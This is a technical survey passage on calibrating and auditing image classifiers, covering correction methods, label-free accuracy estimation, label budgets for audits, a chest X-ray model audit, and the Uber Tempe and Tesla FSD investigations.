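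In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with a halved Brier score of 0.1555, correcting the confidences of the two groups improves the score by 0.0055. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.78, also brings ECE to zero, but it worsens the score by 0.016.

The table gives average changes, multiplied by 100, over the 20 multi-class vision experiments. Positive numbers are improvements. Isotonic regression and histogram binning correct each class separately.

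| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0.00 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | 0.29 | 5.12 | −0.62 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.06 | 3.06 | −1.33 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
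| Matrix scaling without penalties | −10.12 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

Binning with equal-mass bins improved ECE by 6.7 points but lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. It ranks well above Dirichlet calibration by ECE but far below it by Brier score.

Structured matrix scaling ranked first, and in a typical vision experiment it beat about 95% of the competing methods. It has the same $K^2 + K$ parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but it penalises the offsets, the links between classes and the class multipliers separately. The strength of each penalty depends on the number of classes and the number of calibration images. Its advantage over unpenalised matrix scaling supports the earlier suspicion that matrix scaling failed in 2017 because of how it was fitted.

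On ImageNet, structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters and was too slow to run. Ensemble temperature scaling ranked first there. It averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and equal probabilities for all classes, using fitted weights. However, ordinary temperature scaling improved log loss more, by 0.040 compared with 0.026.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections beat binning. The evidence is strong against histogram binning but weaker against isotonic regression, which also produces steps. On the multi-class vision data, isotonic regression improved the Brier score slightly more than its smoothed variant did (4.16 against 4.08), and it also did better on two-class vision data. Both differences are well within the margin of error, and both versions made the score worse on ImageNet.

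The poor result for Dirichlet calibration seems to contradict Kull and colleagues, who found it better than temperature scaling on average. They used cross-validation to choose the strength of its penalties for each network, while CalArena uses fixed settings for every method. That difference may explain much of the disagreement, so this result isn't a good reason for an operator who can do this tuning to dismiss the method.

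#### Logits against log-probabilities

All the methods in CalArena start from probabilities, because many models provide nothing else. Methods designed for logits receive log-probabilities instead. To check whether this hurts them, Berta and colleagues reran temperature, vector and matrix scaling on the vision models' raw logits. They could not distinguish any difference from noise on the 20 multi-class experiments. Kull and colleagues had found a real but tiny advantage for logits. Matrix scaling on logits gave a lower log loss than the equivalent method on log-probabilities for 11 of 14 networks, but on average the improvement was less than 1%.

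On ImageNet, vector scaling did much worse on raw logits, and it never improved on the uncorrected model. Unlike temperature scaling, vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, so the overall level of the logits affects the result instead of canceling out. For example, with multipliers of 1.1 for car and 1 for the other two classes, the logits (3, 1, 0) give "car" a confidence of 0.88 and (−7, −9, −10) give it 0.73, although both gave 0.84 before scaling.

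The level of the logits is therefore the main signal for the energy score, but it interferes with some corrections. Saved logits support both uses, because the level is easy to remove later.

#### The small share of vision

Of the 1,791 experiments in CalArena's summary table, 41 (2.3%) use images. Five are CIFAR-10 tasks that Berta and colleagues reduced to two classes, animals and machines. The 20 multi-class experiments cover only six datasets, and networks that share a dataset tend to make similar errors, so the published intervals for vision are probably too narrow.

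None of the vision datasets is shifted, so the ranking shows only which correction works best on images like those used for fitting. Hekler and colleagues' results show that the same correction can do harm on other images. Methods that need features or images can't be ranked, which excludes density-aware calibration and every method that changes the training.

### When only thresholded decisions are visible

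A vendor's product may reveal only whether a probability reached a threshold, such as by sounding an alarm when the pedestrian probability is at least 0.5. With one fixed threshold, an auditor can detect only large calibration errors from the log. If 90% of the alarms are right, the hidden probabilities could average 0.9, which would be calibrated, or 0.6, which would be far too low. If only 40% are right, the probabilities are too high by at least 0.1 on average, because each was at least 0.5.

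An auditor who can change the threshold from one image to the next can compute much more. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for estimating proper scores, calibration error and a temperature in two-class problems from a single yes-or-no answer per labelled example.

For the halved Brier score, the auditor draws a random threshold $T$ between 0 and 1 for each image and asks whether the hidden probability $s$ is at least $T$. The image then scores:

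- $2(1 - T)$ if it is positive and the answer is no,
- $2T$ if it is negative and the answer is yes,
- 0 otherwise.

The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For example, a positive image with $s = 0.8$ has a Brier score of $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$. The threshold $T$ exceeds 0.8 one time in five, and when it does, $2(1 - T)$ averages 0.2, so the expected score is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

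Hiding the probabilities adds noise to the estimated scores. For the Brier score, it adds a variance of at most 1/3 per image, or a standard error of at most 0.006 with 10,000 images. For log loss, the added noise can be much larger when the model makes confident mistakes, so Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1.

Calibration error is harder to estimate because a single answer at one threshold can't place an image in a bin. One estimator assigns a different threshold to each group of images and takes differences between neighbouring groups. According to its error bound, which simulations matched closely, halving the estimator's typical error takes about 32 times as many images. With visible probabilities and the best number of bins, the corresponding bound implies 8 times as many.

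In tests with four language models answering yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling with one query per calibration example recovered over 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities gave. Plaud and colleagues didn't test image models, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the kind of input. An auditor could use the method on a medical product with an adjustable sensitivity setting, as long as the setting corresponds to a known probability threshold and the auditor can run labelled scans through the product.

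### What has to accompany the numbers

A log can satisfy a legal duty to keep records and still be useless for an audit if nobody knows which model produced it. The numbers need some context:

| Information | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model version, including any fitted temperature | Opposite errors in two versions can cancel, and stored features no longer match the right last-layer weights |
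| Preprocessing, such as cropping, resizing and compression | Running the model again on a saved image may give different logits |
| Time, and the drive or patient | Changes over time stay hidden, and near-identical images pass for independent ones |
| Sensor state, such as the camera or scanner, its exposure and any dirt on the lens | The auditor can't measure errors separately for each condition |
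| Threshold, resulting action and sampling rate | The auditor can't reconstruct why the system acted or correct for selective logging |
| Label source | Labelling errors look like miscalibration, or conceal it |

Even without drift, frames recorded close together in time can be nearly identical. A car that follows the same lorry for a minute at 30 frames a second records 1,800 such frames, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be far too narrow. If the log identifies each drive, the auditor can compute the interval by resampling whole drives instead of individual frames.

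The label source deserves as much attention as the model. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of images at random. Predictions that a calibrated model makes with 0.99 confidence will then appear correct only about 94% of the time, and the auditor will falsely report overconfidence. An audit can also miss real overconfidence if the person who supplies the label has already seen the model's prediction. Suppose a model is right on 80% of scans with an average confidence of 0.90, and a radiologist who sees its predictions first accepts half of the wrong ones. Its measured accuracy will be 90%, which matches its average confidence.

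## Estimating accuracy and calibration when deployment data have few or no labels

Every measure of calibration compares predictions with true labels, which are seldom available after deployment. When a car's perception model labels an object a bicycle, nobody checks whether it was one. A hospital may confirm a diagnosis weeks after the scan, and only for some patients. The operator still has labelled images from before deployment and the model's outputs on the new images. Several methods use these to estimate accuracy on the new images.

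The simplest estimate is the mean confidence, which equals accuracy in a calibrated model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}] = P(\hat{Y} = Y).$$

This holds only if the model is calibrated on the new images, and the operator doesn't know whether it is. The recalibrated classifier in the earlier fog example had a mean confidence of 59% and an accuracy of 45%, so the estimate would be 14 points too high.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) measured how far mean confidence was from true accuracy for 12 ImageNet networks on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. The average error was 9.2 points, compared with 23 points for assuming that accuracy had not changed. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled a network, mean confidence was off by 47.6 points.

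A good accuracy estimate also gives a lower bound on calibration error, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If other evidence showed that accuracy in fog was near 45%, ECE would be at least about 14%. A gap of zero doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

### Difference of confidences and thresholded confidence

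Take a model with these confidences on ten labelled images from before deployment and ten unlabelled new ones:

- Original images, with 7 of 10 labels right: 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.58, 0.45
- New images: 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.69, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40

Mean confidence is 0.81 on the original images and 0.71 on the new ones, so the simplest estimate of the new accuracy is 71%. But the model was overconfident by 11 points on the original images. Difference of confidences, the method that Guillory and colleagues proposed, assumes that the overconfidence stays the same:

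$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - (\bar{C}_{\text{old}} - \bar{C}_{\text{new}}) = 0.70 - (0.81 - 0.71) = 0.60,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\bar{C}$ is mean confidence. If temperature scaling has already made confidence match accuracy on the original images, this is the same as using mean confidence.

On the natural shifts, difference of confidences was off by 7.2 points on average. Guillory and colleagues reduced this to 5.0 by using labelled images with artificial distortions to fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. This version also assumes that real shifts follow the same line as the distortions. It was still off by 38.9 points on ImageNet-A.

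Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has two steps:

1. On the labelled original images, find a threshold such that the share of images above it equals the accuracy. Seven of the ten labels above are right, so the threshold must lie between the seventh and eighth confidences, for instance at 0.75.
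2. On the new images, count the share above the same threshold. Four of the ten confidences exceed 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 40%.

The three estimates for the same ten images are therefore 71%, 60% and 40%. ATC's estimate is exact if as many predictions above the threshold are wrong as predictions below it are right. If the model becomes confidently wrong on new images, more predictions above the threshold are wrong, and the estimate is too high.

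The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, for a DenseNet after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" trains two copies of the network with different randomness and estimates the error rate as the share of images on which they disagree.

| New images | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, collected differently | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
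| ImageNet with artificial distortions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC was clearly the best of the four, but a 14.5-point error on new subtypes could easily make a failing model look acceptable.

A change in how common the classes are causes a similar problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate threshold or correction for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts in three imbalanced tasks, including skin photographs from seven other collections, this lowered ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When the new images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error of their methods fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points,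 still too large to be useful. Even with the class-by-class corrections, estimates of sensitivity, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly, were off by 15 points on average.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that the mean confidence of radar detectors is also sensitive to such changes. The paper's alternative compares the predictions with the class frequencies in the training data, and most of its errors stayed below 10 points. This comparison makes sense only if the true class frequencies are still close to those in training.

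### Agreement between models

An operator with several models can do without confidences altogether. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks give the same label. They transformed these rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and plotted agreement on new images against agreement on original ones. On many shifts the points lay close to a line, and the accuracies of the individual networks lay close to the same line. This suggests a simple procedure:

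1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the original images and on the new ones.
2. Fit the line $\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + b$ to these agreement rates.
3. Put a model's accuracy on the labelled original images into the same equation.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the fitted values were $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A model with 95% accuracy on clear images has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. The line maps this to $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 = 1.192$, or an estimated accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies would give 87.4%.

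The method assumes that the two lines coincide, and an operator can partly check this without labels by seeing whether the agreement rates fall on a line. They did on six of the eight shifts in the main comparison, where a line explained at least 97% of the variation. A line explained only 23% for tissue slides from other hospitals and 42% for camera-trap animals. A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.5 points on the foggy images and about 5 points on the slides and animals. ATC was off by 12 points on both the slides and the animals.

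*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement between models can increase under shift even while their predictions are consistently wrong. The check also requires independent models. Saved copies of one network from different stages of its training can replace them, with errors of 2 to 4 points in two tests, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually has neither.

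### Why no method can work for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, accuracy on new images can be determined only if the original labelled data and the new unlabelled images together fix $P(y \mid x)$ on the new images, but these data usually do not.

Consider a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease. The scan shows a shadow in 90 of the 100 sick patients and in 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A classifier that labels every shadow "disease" is right for 900 of the 1,000. At a second clinic, 500 scans in 1,000 show a shadow, and there are at least two possible reasons:

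- **The disease is more common.** If 500 patients are sick, and shadows are as frequent as before among the sick and among the healthy, 450 + 50 scans show one. Accuracy is still 90%.
- **Shadows are more common, and mean the same as before.** Half of the patients with a shadow are sick, so the classifier is right on 250 of these scans and on about 494 of the other 500. Accuracy is 74%.

The first case is label shift and the second is covariate shift. The unlabelled scans look identical in both, so any method that uses only them and the original data must give the same estimate in both cases, however many unlabelled scans it has. That estimate will be wrong by about 8 points or more in at least one of them.

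### How well the predictions held in ODP-Bench

How often this matters in practice depends on the shifts a system encounters. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimation methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets, 27 of them image datasets. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

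| Shift | Dataset | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial distortion | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Artificial distortion | ImageNet-C, most severe | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Background | NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Style | DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Camera location | iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
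| Other hospitals | Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| One group of patients | CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on distorted CIFAR images, which earlier studies used most. Results on natural shifts were mixed, and every method failed on some of them. On the tissue slides, agreement ranked models largely in reverse order of accuracy, although Baek and colleagues' check would have alerted the operator to the problem.

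The worst results came from three datasets whose test images show a group that the training data misrepresent. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people in the training set are women, so networks learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. The benchmark's researchers attribute the poor results to such misleading associations. A further test supports this explanation, because the methods mostly kept working when the researchers split another dataset by class, which creates groups without a misleading association. The correlations for the three group datasets are imprecise, though, since each is based on 30 models and between 180 and 661 test images.

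Even a correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true accuracy doesn't mean the estimates are close. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly, which is good enough for choosing between them but not for deciding whether the deployed model is still safe.

### A drift alarm is not evidence of lost accuracy

Many monitoring systems compare recent outputs with earlier ones instead of estimating accuracy. They raise an alarm when, for example, mean confidence or the share of each label has changed by more than chance would explain. In the second clinic, the share of scans labelled "disease" would rise from 18% to 50% and set off the alarm, but operators still wouldn't know whether accuracy had dropped to 74% or stayed at 90%.

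Alarms can also respond to changes too small to matter. If confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the monitor compares two sets of 100,000 independent images, a fall in mean confidence from 0.900 to 0.898 is about three standard errors. Most statistical tests would flag it, but an equal fall in accuracy would be only 0.2 percentage points.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. At a third clinic, 180 scans in 1,000 again show a shadow, but most of the shadows are old scars and only 18 of those patients are sick. If the classifier is right on only those 18 and still right on 810 of the other 820 scans, its accuracy is 83%. Its outputs have not changed, so an alarm based on them cannot detect the lower accuracy.

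Several changes may also happen at once, such as older patients arriving in the same month that a scanner starts saving darker images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on label-free estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, commonly that $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to label some images. Labels for 100 random scans from the second clinic would usually settle the question. If 74 of the model's predictions were right, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 65% to 83%, which excludes 90%. Cases like the third clinic are a reason to label a few images regularly even when no alarm has sounded.

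### How many labels an audit needs

For a random sample of independent images, the number of labels needed to estimate an accuracy $p$ to within $\pm m$ with 95% confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

When accuracy is near 90%, estimating it to within ±5 points takes 139 labels, ±2 points takes 865, and ±1 point takes 3,458. The total number of images barely matters unless the sample is a large share of them. With only 1,000 images in total, ±2 points takes 464 labels instead of 865.

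Estimating calibration takes more labels than estimating accuracy. To check to within 2 points whether predictions with confidence near 0.95 are right 95% of the time, an auditor needs about 457 labeled images in that confidence band. If the band holds a tenth of all images, a random sample would have to contain about 4,570 images. Sampling only from the band avoids most of that labeling, if the system stored its confidences.

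The same idea can make accuracy estimates cheaper. Stratified sampling divides the images into groups, such as bands of confidence, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 8,000 images have high confidence and 99% accuracy, and another 2,000 have low confidence and 60% accuracy, which makes 91.2% overall. For a precision of ±2 points:

- A simple random sample needs 771 labels.
- Proportional allocation, in which each group's share of the labels matches its share of the images, needs 538.
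- Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to groups with more varied results, needs 303, with 136 from the confident group and 167 from the other.

Neyman allocation oversamples difficult images, so the plain average of its 303 results would be about 78%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each result by the image's chance of selection:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i},$$

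where $N$ is the number of images, $S$ is the labelled sample, $c_i$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selection. Each confident image then counts for about 59 images and each of the others for about 12, which brings the expected estimate back to 91.2%.

If a simple random sample of $n$ labels already exists, the difference estimator can improve it afterwards. It starts from the mean confidence over all images and adds the average error found in the sample:

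$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (c_i - \hat{p}_i),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence for image $i$. This resembles difference of confidences, except that it measures the overconfidence on the new images instead of assuming it. Poor confidences make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compared these options for a CLIP model on a range of classification tasks. Stratifying by predicted accuracy made the estimates about ten times as efficient on CIFAR-10 but no more efficient on some other tasks. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) had found that stratification could cut the variance by over 65%, with smaller reductions for less accurate classifiers.

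Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and advise caution with Neyman allocation on shifted data, because the predicted accuracies may be wrong. In the example above, if the model were only 90% accurate on the confident images, the 303 labels would estimate accuracy to within ±4.3 points, slightly worse than the ±4.1 from a simple random sample of the same size.

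### Three hospitals and up to 200 labels

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how useful small samples are when a model gives no confidence scores. It examined three models (MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med) on X-ray collections from three institutions: MIMIC-CXR (US intensive care), OpenI (US outpatients) and PadChest (a Spanish hospital). The models stated whether each of six findings, such as an enlarged heart, was present or absent, either in a written report or in answer to separate yes-or-no questions. This produced over 345,000 predictions.

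Performance at one institution was a poor guide to performance at another. Based on MedGemma's results on OpenI and PadChest, 97.0% of its statements on MIMIC-CXR were expected to match the reference labels, but only 60.2% did. This is probably partly because findings are rare in OpenI and PadChest, so a model can score well there by never reporting any. MedGemma's written reports asserted no findings in 21,862 judgments on PadChest. LLaVA-Med reported no findings in its 60,070 written judgments, but reported every finding when asked yes-or-no questions. A model that never detects disease can therefore have a high rate of agreement, so an audit also needs the error rate among patients who have the finding.

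The researchers then compared ten ways of estimating how often a given kind of statement, such as "pneumothorax absent", is right at a new institution. They used MedGemma's and CheXagent's written reports and budgets of 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 local labels. With six findings and two possible answers, even 200 labels leave only about 17 per kind of statement on average. The Beta-Binomial estimator deals with this by combining the local count with a prior from the other institutions:

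$$\hat{P} = \frac{y + \alpha}{n + \alpha + \beta},$$

where $y$ of $n$ local statements were right. If the prior is worth ten labels with nine right ($\alpha = 9$, $\beta = 1$) and 6 of 10 local statements are right, the estimate is 75%.

The table shows results for six of the ten estimators, averaged over the settings with local labels. Calibration error here is for the auditor's estimates, because the written reports contain no confidence values.

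| Estimator | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all statements | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| Pooled model with shared effects | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| Pooled model with hospital-by-finding effects | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| The same, with extra weight on local labels | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Logistic model of local labels only | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| Beta-Binomial | 0.054 | 0.085 |

Giving local labels more influence helped greatly on average, but nearly all the improvement came from MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, with 200 labels for MedGemma, calibration error was 0.366 for the single rate and 0.078 for Beta-Binomial. Three institutions are too few to establish a general ranking. Choosing an estimator by its results at the other institutions did worse than always using Beta-Binomial, with a Brier score of 0.108. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the observed count only 87% of the time, and 78%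 on MIMIC-CXR, so a hospital should treat such intervals as too narrow.

Software extracted most of the reference labels from written reports, and a researcher who reread 150 studies agreed with those labels only moderately. On MIMIC-CXR, most of MedGemma's statements had no definite label to compare with, so the results cover only the statements that did.

Yu and colleagues used stored predictions to repeat the statistical analysis without running the models. A newer version of the fitting software reproduced the Beta-Binomial results almost exactly but changed the calibration error of some logistic estimators by up to 0.23. In about a third of those fits, the data did not determine one of the coefficients, and the two versions gave it different values.

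The predictions were harder to reproduce. The researchers had kept the prompts and generation settings, but not a full record of how they selected and preprocessed the images or which tokens their code read as "yes" and "no". They regenerated only MedGemma's written reports, which matched the stored ones exactly. They therefore call the yes-or-no results exploratory and can't tell whether LLaVA-Med's uniform answers came from the model, the prompt or the software that read its output. The prediction tables also lack patient identifiers, so nobody can use them to check whether the same patient appears in both the fitting and the test data.

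For the yes-or-no questions, confidence computed from the saved logits of the two answers ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 79.6% for MedGemma and 74.3% for CheXagent. None of the ten estimators could rank identical answers from the same hospital, such as "pneumothorax absent", because each gives them all the same probability.

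## Audits of perception systems in use on roads and in clinics

In the chest X-ray audit, the researchers analyzed predictions they had produced and saved themselves. Once a system is in use on roads or in a hospital, its maker usually decides what to save, and outsiders tend to see the records only after something goes wrong. One of the most detailed public accounts of such records concerns a fatal crash in 2018.

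### Tempe, 2018: a log of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, which combined cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Uber gave its recorded data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigators. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

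| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
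| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. The log shows that each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted her path from that movement and the usual behaviour of the labelled class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane rather than cross it.

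Uber's car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and its software limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left just enough room to stop. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It alerted the operator only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

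Uber's software labeled objects it could not identify as "other". Much of the research on OOD detection aims to produce such a warning. The software predicted no movement for "other" objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A detector that correctly flags an unfamiliar object is of little use if the planning software then treats the object as harmless.

The published timeline omits confidences, so it doesn't show whether the system gave "bicycle" a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. If it was 0.4, the classifier's output would have reflected the uncertainty, and the fault would lie mainly in software that acted on the top label alone. A probability of 0.99 would mean the classifier itself was wrong with high confidence. Even with the confidences, judging calibration would take labelled records from many ordinary drives, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about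 50,000 times.

Investigators also used the records to examine what would have happened if Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, had been active. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

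The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than perception, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators could draw conclusions about the software from the log, but they needed a camera facing the driver's seat to see where the operator was looking.

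### Tesla's visibility detector

The second case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a widely available consumer system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calls this the degradation detection system.

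NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes and was examining six more.

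NHTSA reported in its 2026 summary that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and an updated version.

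Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate a rate, since three out of nine in a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. These nine are not a random sample, because a drive on which the detector gave a timely warning and the driver braked would not appear among them.

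The list of crashes may also be incomplete. Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA concluded in its summary closing the first stage (2026) that this could have led to under-reporting. Missing crashes could bias an audit as well as reduce its sample. For example, a company that searched its records only for crashes in which the car had displayed a visibility alert would find the detector's successes and late warnings but miss every crash in which the detector gave no alert. NHTSA's definition guards against this by also counting crashes where a later review or a customer's complaint points to poor visibility.

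### What the regulator asked for

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them closely match the questions an auditor would ask about any detector.

| Request | What NHTSA asked for | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Miles driven each month, by driving mode | How many crashes per mile? |
| 7 | How the system recognises poor visibility, such as by confidence scores, and the delay before it does so, warns the driver and disengages | Does the warning come in time? |
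| 7 | Conditions the system cannot recognise | Which blind spots does Tesla already know about? |
| 8 | Greatest distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much does perception deteriorate? |
| 9 | Software version, alerts, vehicle logs and video for each crash | What did the system perceive, and when? |
| 13 | The confidence threshold that triggers each alert | Where did Tesla set the balance between misses and false alarms? |
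| 15 | True and false positives and negatives, cut-offs, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data | How often does the detector miss, and did its test data include the conditions that matter? |
| 16 | The same four counts for updates meant to reduce false braking, and any trade-offs | Did fewer false alarms mean more misses? |

The four counts in request 15 give the two basic error rates. If TP, FN, FP and TN are the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, then

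$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

Neither rate shows how many alerts would be right on the road, where poor visibility is presumably much rarer than in a test set built to include it. The counts also need to be reported with the delays from request 7. Suppose a car drives through a dust cloud for ten seconds at 65 mph, and the detector misses the first three seconds and then flags every frame. It would score 70% by frames and get full credit by events, even though the car travelled 87 metres before the first alert.

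Request 16 concerns the same trade-off that led Uber to delay braking. A company that gets complaints about cars slowing down for no reason can raise the threshold, and complaints will fall even if the detector hasn't improved. Telling a better detector from a less sensitive one requires counts from before and after the change on the same test data.

Even full answers might not show whether the detector's confidences are calibrated, because the four counts describe it at only one threshold. NHTSA didn't ask for a general file of confidences and true conditions. Its request for crash logs could cover confidences if Tesla stored them, but crashes alone would be a poor basis for measuring calibration.

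The agency also asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked whether each of 15 public statements and videos was accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that claim may react more slowly to a warning, however good the detector is.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

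Tesla says that FSD is an assistance system and that drivers must pay attention and take over when necessary. In April 2025 the company also said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim and for a list of the cars that have the feature. Even if the claim is right about glare, it would not show that the system can handle fog or dust, which can block light before it reaches the camera.

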